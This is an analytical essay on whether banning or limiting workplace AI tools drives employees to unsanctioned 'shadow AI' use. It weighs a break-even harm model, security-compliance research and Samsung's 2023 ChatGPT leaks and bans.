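# Does restricting AI tools drive unsafe, unsanctioned use?

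## What restrictions and unsanctioned use are, and what would count as a backfire

Employers, schools, governments and AI companies sometimes forbid people to use an AI tool or block their access to it. These tools are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, along with coding assistants and, more recently, agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Critics argue that these restrictions backfire because people who want a tool will keep using it in secret or switch to a worse one. A restriction *backfires* if total harm is higher with it than without it.

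The BBC's *Why employees smuggle AI into work* gives an example from early 2025. Peter (not his real name) is a product manager at a data storage company that offers its staff Google's Gemini chatbot and bans all external AI tools. He uses ChatGPT anyway, through the search tool Kagi. He asks it to respond to his plans as different customers would and to summarise competitors' videos, and he estimates that his employer gains the equivalent of a third of an extra worker for free. He says of the ban, "I think it's a control thing". His story shows that at least one employee got around the ban, but not how many of his colleagues obeyed it or whether using ChatGPT through Kagi is any riskier than using it openly would be.

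### Kinds of restriction

A written ban is a rule with no technical enforcement. In 2023 a Tinder employee told Reuters that the company had a "no ChatGPT rule" but that staff still used the chatbot for routine emails and calendar invitations (Taipei Times, 2023). A network block stops the connection itself. In the same report, a Procter & Gamble employee said ChatGPT did not work on the office network. Reuters could not confirm either account, but they illustrate the difference. A written ban works only if staff obey it. A block works on the office network whether or not they obey, but it has no effect on a phone with its own data connection. Some bans are similarly limited in reach, such as Samsung's 2023 restriction on generative AI, which applied to company devices.

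Other restrictions leave a tool available but limit what people may do with it. An employer can forbid staff to enter client records, or allow a chatbot for drafting but not for hiring decisions. Such limits were more common than bans in Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), a survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals. In that survey, 63% said their organisation limited the data people could enter, and 61% said it limited which tools they could use. A limit can also apply to a single feature. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), and some of these organisations had switched off a tool's agent functions but left the rest available.

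Geographic blocks restrict access by country. A government can order one against a foreign service, or the provider can decline to serve a country. Governments can also advise organisations to block a service. All 27 of the Australian organisations had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, although most preferred to monitor other public chatbots rather than block them.

### Unsanctioned use and prohibited use

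The BBC also spoke to John, a software engineer whose company provides the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. He prefers a rival, Cursor, and uses it without asking because approval would take too long. This breaks no policy, but it is *unsanctioned*, meaning that his employer has not approved the tool. Peter's use is both unsanctioned and *prohibited*, because it breaks an explicit ban. Only Peter's behaviour is direct evidence of what people do under a ban.

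Most published figures mix the two. According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of British employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure would include both John and Peter, and it comes from a company that sells an approved alternative. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that about 41% of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations used chatbots where the employer had no AI policy, and so had neither approved nor forbidden the use. A survey by the accountancy firm EisnerAmper, in Security Magazine (2025), comes closer to measuring defiance of a ban. In it, 28% of American desk workers who used AI said they would do so even if their employer banned it, but this is a stated intention about a hypothetical ban. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis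 (2026) in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. This figure does count rule-breaking, but it can include people who pasted a client file into an approved chatbot as well as people like Peter.

Unsanctioned use at work is commonly called *shadow AI*, after the older *shadow IT*. The practice goes back at least to the first personal computers. In 1981, Bank of America employees began buying PCs and expensing them as office supplies because the data-processing budget had no room for them. The purchasing department noticed in 1982, and the bank then set aside money for small computers. Silic and Back, quoted by Canale and Soulis, later defined shadow IT as any hardware, software or other solution that employees use without formal approval from the IT department. Cloud services made shadow IT far easier to acquire. The term *shadow AI* came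 with generative AI, and *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes it as a deliberate analogy with shadow IT. Its meaning still varies. *AI Trust OS* uses it for AI systems that engineers put into production without telling security or compliance staff, while the BBC and most surveys use it for employees typing into a chatbot. Some of the managers Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed also worried about staff using approved tools in ways nobody has assessed.

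### How common bans are

Outright bans were never the norm, and they have become rare. In a July 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by the Taipei Times, 10% of 2,625 American adults said their employer explicitly banned external AI tools, 22% said it explicitly allowed them, and about a quarter did not know. Cisco's figure for bans, published six months later, was 27%, many of them perhaps temporary. Cisco surveyed privacy and security professionals, who are likely to know their organisation's policy and to work for an organisation large enough to have one. Also in summer 2023, Tech Newsday's *Many organizations want to limit employee access to AI, survey shows* (2023) reported that three quarters of 2,000 IT decision-makers were implementing or considering bans, though those only considering a ban may make up a good deal of that figure.

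Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026), based on responses from September 2025, reported that the share had dropped from 28% to 7% in a year. The sample had nearly doubled in that time, and the label on Cisco's chart covers limits on data entry as well as bans. Still, the series probably tracks bans, because 28% is close to the earlier 27% for bans alone and far below the earlier 63% for data limits. Two European surveys found similarly low shares. In Denmark, 6% of workers in the exposed occupations faced a prohibition in 2024. In Germany, ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), a representative survey of around 1,500 companies in March and April 2026, found that 4% of companies in the information economy and 8% in manufacturing prohibit generative AI.

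ZEW also found that 39% of German manufacturing companies had no clear guidelines and generally tolerated the use of generative AI, about five times as many as forbade it. A lot of unsanctioned use must therefore happen at companies without a ban. Complete bans have become less common, but restrictions in general may not have. Peter's employer, for example, bans every external tool and supplies its own, so it would not be counted in a survey that covers only complete bans on generative AI.

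### The break-even ratio

Suppose that people use a tool N times while it is permitted, and that each use does an average harm of h_p. Total harm is N × h_p. A restriction then stops a share d of this use, the *deterred share*. That leaves (1 − d) × N uses, each with an average harm of h_r. Dividing both totals by N, harm falls only if

(1 − d) × h_r < h_p

or, put differently, only if h_r / h_p is less than 1 / (1 − d). This last quantity is the *break-even ratio*: how many times more harmful each remaining use must be, compared with permitted use, before the restriction backfires.

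| Deterred share (d) | Uses left out of 100 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

If a rule stops a fifth of use, it backfires when the remaining use becomes more than 25% more harmful than before. If it stops nine tenths, the remaining use has to become more than ten times as harmful. Widespread disobedience is therefore not enough to show a backfire, because if 80% of use continues exactly as before, harm still falls by a fifth.

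The deterred share has to cover all use, including use that an employer cannot see. Suppose a network log records 100 uses a week before a block and 10 after it. Based on the log alone, d is 0.9 and the break-even ratio is 10. But if 45 of the 90 missing uses have moved to private phones, 55 uses remain, so d is 0.45 and the break-even ratio is about 1.8. This movement from a restricted tool or channel to another is called *displacement*. One of the 27 Australian organisations reported no observed shadow AI and credited early, comprehensive blocking. The block may have worked that well, but shadow AI could also have continued where the organisation did not observe it.

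Because h_r is an average over whatever use remains, it can exceed h_p even if nobody switches to a worse tool. Suppose half of all uses are harmless and the other half do two units of harm each, so that h_p is 1. If a ban deters all the careful people, whose uses were the harmless ones, and nobody else, use falls by half, h_r is 2, and total harm stays the same.

The ratio can also differ between kinds of harm. Moving from a company account to a personal one can make data exposure much worse, but it need not make false or invented output any worse if both accounts use the same model. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) reviewed 24 studies of workplace risk, of which 14 examined data exposure and 9 examined false or invented output, though these counts reflect what researchers study rather than how often each harm occurs.

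Bello and Hastings also built a formal model, from which they conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this result to support the view that prohibition alone does not solve the problem, but it cannot support that view because, in the terms used above, the model has d = 0 for a ban by construction. In the model, an organisation lowers its risk by running more of seven families of security software, and the "prohibition" level is a policy with none of them. Its score for technical controls is therefore zero, and the gap in enforceable protection stays at the starting value of 0.77, compared with 0.08 for an organisation with all seven. Web filtering, which is equivalent to a network block, enters only two levels further up. Bello and Hastings themselves call the model directional and leave empirical validation to later work.

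### Lost benefits

A restriction can reduce harm and still be a bad bargain, because the people who stop lose whatever the tool did for them. Let b be the value of a deterred use, over and above what the person would get by doing the task some other way. The restriction is then worth having only if the harm it removes exceeds the benefit it removes:

h_p − (1 − d) × h_r > d × b

If d = 0.5 and b is 40% of h_p, the highest tolerable ratio of h_r to h_p drops from 2 to 1.6. If b equals h_p, this limit drops to 1 for any value of d. If b exceeds h_p, the restriction is a net loss even when the remaining use is no worse than before.

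Estimates of b vary widely. Nearly one in five of the Danish chatbot users saved more than an hour on each day of use, but when Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to administrative records, they found no effect on adopters' earnings or hours. Peter's figure of a third of a worker is his own guess.

### Why the starting point matters

In two hypothetical firms, a ban stops half of all AI use. The first firm has never supplied an AI tool, and its staff use a consumer chatbot on personal accounts. Those who disobey the ban keep using the same chatbot and accounts, under the same terms of service. Each use is about as harmful as before, or perhaps slightly more harmful because people now hide it and don't ask for advice, so total harm falls by roughly half.

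The other firm has an approved tool, under a contract that keeps its data out of training, and withdraws it. Half the staff stop using AI, and the rest open personal accounts. If each use of a personal account does three times as much harm as a use of the approved tool, total harm rises by 50%, even though staff obey at the same rate as in the first firm. There is reason to expect personal accounts to be more harmful. Ben King of the security firm Okta told Reuters that companies have no contract with many free AI services and so have not put them through their usual risk assessment. Harmonic Security, which sells software for finding shadow AI, told the BBC that about 30% of the AI applications it had seen used train on what users enter, although its chief executive thought it unlikely that anyone could easily get the data back out. Neither remark establishes how much more harmful personal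 accounts are.

Peter's employer, by contrast, restricts external tools but provides Gemini. Some of the displaced use will move to Gemini, under whatever terms the company has agreed, which lowers the average harm of the remaining use. That average may fall below h_p, in which case the restriction cannot backfire unless total use rises.

Whether a restriction backfires depends on how much AI use it stops, where the remaining use moves, and how harmful that use is compared with use before the restriction.

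## The case that restrictions backfire

People who think restrictions backfire believe that a ban stops little use and makes the rest much more harmful. The risk consultancy DNV gives one of the fullest statements of this view in *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, published in its cyber security newsletter in 2026. DNV argues that saying no to AI feels safest to a head of security but is often the most dangerous choice. In DNV's account, employees under pressure to work faster turn to consumer chatbots, and their employer can no longer monitor what they do or manage the risk.

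Other practitioners make similar arguments. Frost (2026), in *Unsanctioned AI tools are a pervasive risk to the business*, writes that security teams "cannot secure what they don't know is there". Goyal (2026) states the claim in the title, *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*. Arko-Adjei (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, thinks organisations now hurrying to write AI policies are repeating old governance mistakes.

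Several of these writers have a commercial interest in this argument, because a client that bans AI and considers the matter closed has less need of their advice. DNV has a cyber security business, Frost is head of technology solutions and consulting at Armata Cyber Security, and Arko-Adjei founded a security consultancy.

DNV's own evidence is also weak. It cites an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools. DNV infers that bans have only led workers to hide their use. But a company without a subscription may have no policy on AI rather than a ban, and a company counts towards the 90% even if only a few of its staff use AI. DNV also mentions the Samsung engineers who uploaded source code to a public chatbot in 2023. According to Canale and Soulis, Samsung banned generative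 AI after discovering that upload, so the leak shows what can go wrong without a ban.

Academic research on why employees break security rules provides better support. Most of it predates ChatGPT and concerns passwords, USB drives and locked screens.

### Why demand survives a ban

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits of compliance for themselves, as well as those they perceived for the organisation. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply up to a point, after which compliance falls off. They call this limited willingness the *compliance budget*, and every demand uses some of it up. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest the idea, but they can't show how large the budget is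 or how fast a particular rule exhausts it.

By this reasoning, a ban on a useful AI tool is burdensome, and most of the burden falls on employees even though the ban mainly protects the employer. Locking a screen takes a second, but an employee who obeys a chatbot ban loses whatever time the chatbot would have saved, every time the task comes up. For nearly one in five of the Danish users that Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed, this would be more than an hour on each day of use.

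The theory also predicts a side effect that the break-even ratio leaves out. If all security rules draw on the same budget, an employee who has used it up following the AI ban may become careless about passwords or encryption, so the ban could do harm even if everyone obeyed it.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) give the most detailed account of what people do when a rule gets in their way. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, they analysed 118 interviews with staff of a large multinational in Britain and the United States, mostly in junior and lower to middle management positions. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 47 described cases where following the rules slowed their work, and 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their main task. Slow responses from the IT department had led 38 to devise their own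 solutions.

Kirlappos and his colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the measures that security-conscious employees invent when they think they cannot comply with the official ones. One man had no encrypted USB stick, so he copied files to an unencrypted one and deleted them afterwards. He knew this was imperfect but found it quicker than following the policy. Someone using AI might similarly remove a client's name from a contract before pasting it into a personal chatbot account. This should do less harm than pasting the contract unchanged. But Kirlappos and his colleagues warn that such measures can create a false sense of security, because employees don't understand all the risks. In the AI example, the rest of the contract may still identify the client.

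Some of the same researchers had already interviewed 126 employees for *Comply or die is dead*, which also found that conflict with productive work was a central reason for breaking policy. People give similar reasons for unsanctioned AI use. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) describes a survey by Ricoh, a seller of workplace technology, in which workers mentioned speed and the extra work that approved tools create. Because of that extra work, an employer can leave demand unmet even after it has bought a tool.

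### Where the use goes

At the multinational, 43 employees used practices outside the policy when their tasks were blocked. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so it would get through the company's filter. Thirteen described using colleagues' accounts because their own access took so long to arrive, in one case about four months. Twelve kept local copies of files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was unreliable.

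Hospitals offer more extreme examples. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. Their funding came partly from the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation, so they had no product to promote. They found that workarounds were the norm. Staff at one hospital put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Whole units shared a device's password and taped it to the device.

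These clinicians had reasons. One physician's dictation system timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into, and he estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. A medical informatics officer complained that routine password expiry "forces everyone to write down their password". The rule is meant to make passwords safer, but it backfires when people leave them on sticky notes. Koppel and colleagues also report workarounds that endangered patients. One records system would not let clinicians end a session until they had ordered blood thinners, even for patients already taking them, so they ordered a second dose, left the system, and logged in again to cancel it.

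An employee facing an AI ban has an easier workaround than any of these, which is to use a personal phone. The employee already carries one, and it may have the free version of the chatbot on it. DNV points out that uploading a screenshot from a personal device is enough to leak confidential information.

A nurse, however, cannot treat patients without the medication system, and so has to get past the log-in somehow. Most office workers can still write the email or summarise the report themselves, as they did a few years ago, and some will do so even if it annoys them. The hospital findings are therefore a better guide to how people behave when a rule gets in the way of an essential task than to how many would defy a ban on a convenience. They apply more closely to someone whose workload now assumes the use of AI.

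### What the employer can no longer see

When staff use a chatbot through a company account, the employer can log their use, control who has access, and agree with the provider on how long to keep the data. DNV notes that a personal account on a personal device leaves the employer with no log. If confidential data leaks that way, investigators have no traffic to examine because the data never crossed the company's network.

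Canale and Soulis cite a systematic review of 107 studies, which found that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT in their companies. They also cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after they were discovered. Organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest under the management of either the IT department or the business unit that used them, but they could do this only because they had found the systems.

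How much visibility an employer loses by banning AI tools depends on how much it had before. A company that withdraws its own chatbot loses a full record of use. If staff were using personal accounts on the office network, the company could perhaps see that they were visiting a chatbot but had little idea what they were typing, so it loses some visibility when they move to their phones, but much less. If they were already using their phones, the company loses no visibility.

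### Asking for advice and reporting mistakes

Someone who uses a chatbot openly can ask whether a document is safe to paste into it, and can tell the security team after pasting the wrong one. Under a ban, doing either means admitting they broke the rules. If people keep quiet as a result, they make more mistakes, and their employer learns of each one later or never. Each remaining use would then be more harmful, even if people kept using the same tool and account.

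The evidence is mostly indirect. Eighteen of the 118 employees at the multinational said their managers helped them decide what information they could share, and employees who hid what they were doing would lose that kind of help. Eight said they had reported security problems and that nothing seemed to come of it. The interviewees also spoke freely about breaking policy after the company's head of security promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. This is consistent with the idea that fear of consequences normally keeps people quiet, but the researchers had no comparison group without the promise.

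People who avoid the security team may still take advice from others. At the multinational, 57 employees said they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues. In the hospitals, staff often taught newcomers the workarounds as correct practice. Under an AI ban, employees may well keep asking each other which tools to use and what to leave out of a prompt. The advice could be sensible, but the people giving it may know no more about the risks than the person asking.

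In the 2025 global study that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their AI use. The survey covered people with and without bans. Some may have hidden their use to avoid looking lazy or replaceable, and lifting a ban would not remove that motive.

### Why threats of punishment may not help

An employer could respond by enforcing the ban more strictly. In reply, advocates of the backfire view can cite research on *neutralisation*, a theory that the criminologists Sykes and Matza proposed in 1957. They argued that offenders often accept the norm they are breaking but justify the particular case to themselves, which frees them from guilt.

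In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) applied this theory to information security. Their survey used short hypothetical scenarios. In one, a manager copies a customer database with credit card numbers to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can work on a trip. Company policy forbids this, and he knows that a colleague recently received a reprimand for it. Respondents estimated how likely they were to do the same and rated how far they agreed with justifications, for example that it is all right to violate a policy to get a job done.

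Agreement with this family of justifications, which criminologists call the appeal to higher loyalties, had a correlation of 0.66 with the intention to break the rule, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the claim that no harm results, the correlation was 0.53. For expected formal punishment it was only −0.28, so people who expected more punishment were somewhat less inclined to break the rule. Peter, the BBC's product manager, might well choose the first justification, since he thinks his employer is getting extra work for free. The respondents gave their intentions and their justifications in the same questionnaire, so some may have first decided that they would copy the database and then agreed with whatever made this sound reasonable.

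*Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) reports a larger study of 615 employees of one multinational in 48 countries, each of whom read one of six vignettes. Neither formal punishment nor the disapproval of others had a significant effect on intentions, while justifications again made violations more likely. Telling a random selection of participants that the character knew the act was against policy also made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that rules don't matter, because all six acts already broke the company's policy and many participants would have known that without being told.

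Moral belief was by far the strongest influence in the study by Vance and colleagues. Employees who thought the violation was wrong were much less likely to say they would commit it. This is a problem for the backfire view because it suggests that a ban can work without threats when people think they ought to respect it.

Punishment may also work when it is severe enough. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) gave future auditors vignettes about falsifying working papers to hide a security problem, which could cost an auditor the licence to practise. The prospect of punishment did reduce participants' intentions to falsify the papers, although they could still rationalise doing so, for instance by blaming pressure from a supervisor. Few employers would want to end someone's career for using a chatbot to write an email, so the weaker results are probably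 a better guide to ordinary AI bans. The threat of dismissal might be a stronger deterrent at a bank or hospital that dismisses people for exposing client records.

### When the rule itself provokes people

The arguments so far assume that people break a ban because they want the tool. Another possible motive is *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away. Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model (CRCM) to explain opposing motivations to comply*, studied how 320 working professionals would respond to a memo announcing a new security policy. In their model, the organisation's control pushes people towards compliance and reactance pushes them away from it. The data largely supported the model. If reactance were stronger than control, the deterred share would be negative, and people would use AI more after the ban than before.

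Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, surveyed 553 professionals about their reactions to tighter security policies. Those who felt that a policy restricted their freedom were more inclined to misuse the organisation's computers in retaliation, partly because they trusted the organisation less. Advance notice and a good explanation were associated with a weaker reaction. The likelihood, severity and speed of punishment had no significant effect.

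Peter sounds like someone experiencing reactance when he calls his employer's ban "a control thing", but he uses ChatGPT to do his job better, which doesn't look like retaliation. Lowry and colleagues say more about how to introduce a restriction than about whether to have one. A ban announced overnight by memo, without explanation, should provoke more resistance than the same ban introduced with notice and reasons.

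### Studies of generative AI

The vignettes about USB drives and falsified audit papers test general mechanisms, which may work differently with AI. Researchers have started to study AI use at work directly, mainly through interviews and surveys.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. In all but one organisation, the managers described shadow AI as common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Users included administrators with special access rights, and one interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. This supports the claim that demand is strong and that management sees only part of it, even in a heavily regulated sector.

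It is much weaker evidence that bans cause hidden use, since most of these organisations preferred monitoring to blocking. The managers also said that shadow AI existed before their organisations approved any tools and continued afterwards. So hidden use also happens under permissive rules, and what a ban adds to it is unclear.

Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, provide more direct evidence of unsanctioned use. They interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, who have more to lose from a ban than most because generative AI can make them less dependent on sighted colleagues. Some participants whose employers banned the tools used them secretly, and three turned to personal laptops. In other cases, the employer's policy did prevent use. Interviews with volunteers cannot establish how common each response is.

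*Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed people about using ChatGPT at work and analysed 103 whose organisations had a policy separately from 121 whose organisations had none. The policies included compulsory training and limits on confidential documents. The comparison is useful, but employers chose whether to have a policy, and those that did may handle more sensitive data or employ more cautious people. Differences between the groups therefore need not be effects of the policies.

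### The missing comparison

This research explains well why some people break rules. But it seldom compares how much people use a tool, and how much harm results, with and without the rule, which it would have to do to show that restrictions backfire.

Suppose researchers find that 30% of employees copy files to unencrypted drives despite a ban, and in interviews these employees blame deadlines, slow networks and unreasonable policies. They would give the same reasons whether the ban had stopped most of the copying or almost none, so the interviews can't show whether it backfired. If 80% would have copied files without the ban, it has stopped five eighths of the copying, assuming each person copies equally often, and the remaining copying would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful for the ban to backfire. If only 32% would have, the ban has stopped almost none of the copying, and an increase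 in harm of about 7% would be enough.

The multinational's count of 43 employees who got around a blocked task includes anyone who mentioned doing so, whether once or every day. Koppel's team collected dozens of workarounds in order to understand them, but did not count how often staff logged in as the rules required. In the vignette studies, people predicted how they would behave in situations where the rule was already in place. None of these studies measured the share of people whom the restrictions deterred.

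Kirlappos and colleagues concede that strict technical controls may prevent shadow security from developing. They object that such controls breed resentment and widen the divide between staff and the security department. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't show that people will always get around the controls. Their argument is also consistent with the experience of the Australian organisation that blocked unapproved AI tools early and reported no shadow AI.

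Harm is even harder to establish. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents at any of the 27 organisations, despite the unsanctioned use their interviewees described. Most of that use may be fairly harmless. But if restrictions hide AI use, as the backfire view claims, these organisations would also have trouble noticing incidents.

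## The case for restricting even if some people disobey

Supporters of restrictions can accept that some employees will break any rule that slows them down. They compare how much confidential data people paste into chatbots under the rule with how much they would have pasted without it. If a ban stops a third of use and the rest continues as before, the harm falls by a third.

A ban that only some people obey helps more when each violation does separate harm. If each upload exposes a different client, halving the uploads halves the damage. But with a single trade secret, the first leak may do all the damage. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the secret, the chance of at least one leak over 1,000 uses is 63%, and a ban that halves use lowers it to 39%. Over 10,000 uses, the same ban only lowers it from nearly 100% to about 99%. A half-obeyed ban therefore protects a law firm's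 client files much better than it protects one crucial design at a company with thousands of heavy users.

### What happened at Samsung

Samsung imposed a ban after leaks, but one of its divisions had lifted an earlier ban less than three weeks before those leaks. People usually leave out the earlier ban when they tell the story.

Jeong (2023), in the Korean business magazine article *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported that Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces because it feared leaks. On 11 March 2023 its chip-making division, Device Solutions, allowed the chatbot so that staff could keep up with changes in technology. The Register also cites productivity as a reason. In a notice, the division asked staff to be careful and not to enter private information. Device eXperience, which makes phones and home appliances, kept its ban.

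The chip division had three leaks in under 20 days. One employee pasted source code into ChatGPT to fix an error in a program that downloads measurement data about chip-making equipment. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with an app from the Korean company Naver, and gave ChatGPT the transcript to write the minutes. Naver is also an outside company, so blocking only ChatGPT might not have kept the meeting confidential.

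Samsung then limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or about a thousand characters of code. This makes it hard to carelessly paste a whole program, although a determined person could still do it in pieces. Samsung also said it would investigate the employees and might block ChatGPT on the company network if anything similar happened again.

The better-known ban came on 28 April. According to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (2023), it applied to the device division, where staff could no longer use ChatGPT, Google Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. They could use them elsewhere but could not enter company information. The chip division, where the leaks happened, curtailed its use of AI without banning it completely. The full ban therefore applied to the division that, by Jeong's account, had never allowed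 ChatGPT.

Samsung let engineers use a consumer chatbot and warned them about confidential data, but within three weeks it had three leaks of the kind it had warned about. Because the chatbot was allowed at the time, the leaks are evidence about permission at least as much as about bans. Supporters of restrictions can fairly argue that people who ignore a ban may also ignore a warning.

The case doesn't show that the earlier block had worked, though. Employees may have pasted code into ChatGPT on their own phones before 11 March without anyone noticing, so it would be wrong to compare three leaks under permission with none under the block. The chip division had also chosen a weak form of permission, because OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT for training (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). In late April, OpenAI said it would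 exclude business subscribers' conversations from training automatically.

### A ban as a way to buy time

Samsung described the April ban as temporary. It told staff that it was reviewing security measures and promised its own tools for translation, summarising documents and software development. An employer that does not yet know whether a chatbot is too dangerous to use can justify banning it during the assessment if it believes that a leak in that time would be harder to undo than a few months without the tool.

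Waiting got Samsung better options. It developed an in-house AI platform, Gauss, and outside providers began to sell services designed for companies. On 12 June 2026 the device division started to allow ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude, as Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. The chip division had not yet set a date. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a business version of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including chip staff, and for device staff worldwide. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*, mentions data protection and access controls among the features of the business version of ChatGPT. Samsung was now buying its engineers an OpenAI tool that debugs code, after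 investigating an engineer in 2023 for asking ChatGPT to fix faulty code.

But the temporary ban seems to have lasted just over three years. If ChatGPT would have saved device staff even a few minutes a day, the total loss was large. The need to assess the tool explains only part of the delay, since OpenAI had already promised in 2023 not to train on business customers' data by default. A ban can easily outlast its reason because nothing forces the company to revisit it. If staff leak data through a permitted tool, the company has to respond immediately, but no incident report records the time staff lose under a ban.

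Samsung may have had better reasons for caution about chips than about refrigerators. Samsung and its rival SK hynix both work with what South Korea calls national core technology, and Edaily's *챗GPT·제미나이 필요한데…AI비서냐 AI스파이냐는 걱정* (2026) describes continuing security worries as they adopt outside AI. SK hynix had also banned chatbots at work by May 2023.

### Duties to other people

Some of the data employees paste into chatbots belongs to neither them nor their employer. Dark Reading describes a doctor who entered a patient's name and diagnosis into ChatGPT to have it write a letter to the patient's insurance company. The doctor saved some time, but the patient bore the risk and probably had no say in it. A hospital could hardly justify allowing this by telling the patient that doctors would have done it anyway. The same is true for a lawyer's client, or a government that has shared classified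 material with an ally.

Many supporters of restrictions see this as their main argument, and it doesn't depend on what share of doctors a ban deters. Its weakness is that the hospital's duty is ambiguous. If the duty is never to authorise the disclosure, a ban fulfils it even if doctors ignore the ban. If the duty is to keep the patient's data safe, it also matters where the data ends up, and a ban that sends doctors to their personal phones could breach that duty. Patients presumably want their data to be safe, so the second reading seems closer to what they are owed.

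The duty also concerns the data more than the tool. The doctor could have asked ChatGPT for a blank letter and filled in the name and diagnosis afterwards. A rule against entering patient data would protect the patient as much as a complete ban if doctors followed it equally well. They might not, because "don't use this" is easier to follow and check than "don't enter anything that could identify a patient".

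An exam board has a duty to the other candidates and to whoever relies on the grades. Allowing chatbots because some students will cheat would change what the exam measures for everyone. But if a fifth of students use a chatbot despite a ban, they may get better marks than the students who obeyed, a harm that partial compliance doesn't cause in an office. An exam board that bans AI therefore has a stronger obligation than an employer to enforce the ban, or else to hold the exam in a room without internet access.

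### What a clear rule changes

A clear rule at least tells people whether they may use AI tools, which many respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll did not know. It may also change what they think is right, and moral belief mattered more than punishment in the study by Vance and colleagues. Samsung's ban had a receptive audience. KED Global reports that 65% of respondents to a company survey that April said generative AI posed a security risk.

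A rule can also work through colleagues' disapproval of people who break it. In a 2012 survey, Guo and Yuan found that employees' own disapproval and that of their workgroup deterred security violations, while punishment by the organisation had no significant effect once they accounted for the other two. Vance and colleagues found no significant effect of other people's disapproval, so the question is far from settled. Disapproval could also undermine a ban. If everyone in a team uses ChatGPT and thinks the ban is silly, they might disapprove of a colleague who reports its use.

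A clear rule also helps an employer assign responsibility. An employer that has never mentioned AI will struggle to discipline someone for using it. One that has banned it can act against an employee who uploads a client's file, and can show the client that it had forbidden this. The client may still hold the employer responsible, and the file has still leaked. The rule helps protect the employer in a dispute, but it reduces harm only if it also changes what people do.

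None of this requires a complete ban. Samsung could consider disciplining the three chip employees even though it allowed ChatGPT at the time, because it had told them what not to enter.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people are less likely to break a rule if they expect punishment to be certain, severe and swift. In the simplest version, the deterrent effect depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing a year's pay should then deter someone about as well as a 50% chance of losing a week's pay.

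In studies of information security, the likelihood of being caught often seems to deter people more than the severity of the punishment. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an appendix to a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, lists 53 publications. In one of them, Kuo and colleagues found that nurses were less inclined to violate the privacy of medical records if they thought detection and punishment were likely, while the severity of the punishment made no significant difference. Several others had similar results, and in two of them Herath and Rao even found that harsher punishment was associated with lower intentions to comply. There are exceptions, such as a study in which Jaeger and colleagues found that severity mattered more than certainty among employees who disliked the rules but followed them anyway.

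The average effect is moderate at best. A meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues, also in the appendix, put the effects of both certainty and severity of punishment between 0.30 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Other meta-analyses have found smaller effects, especially for rule-breaking without malicious intent, which describes most unsanctioned AI use. In the most relevant result, Silic and colleagues found that formal punishment, informal punishment and shame all failed to deter people from intending to use shadow IT.

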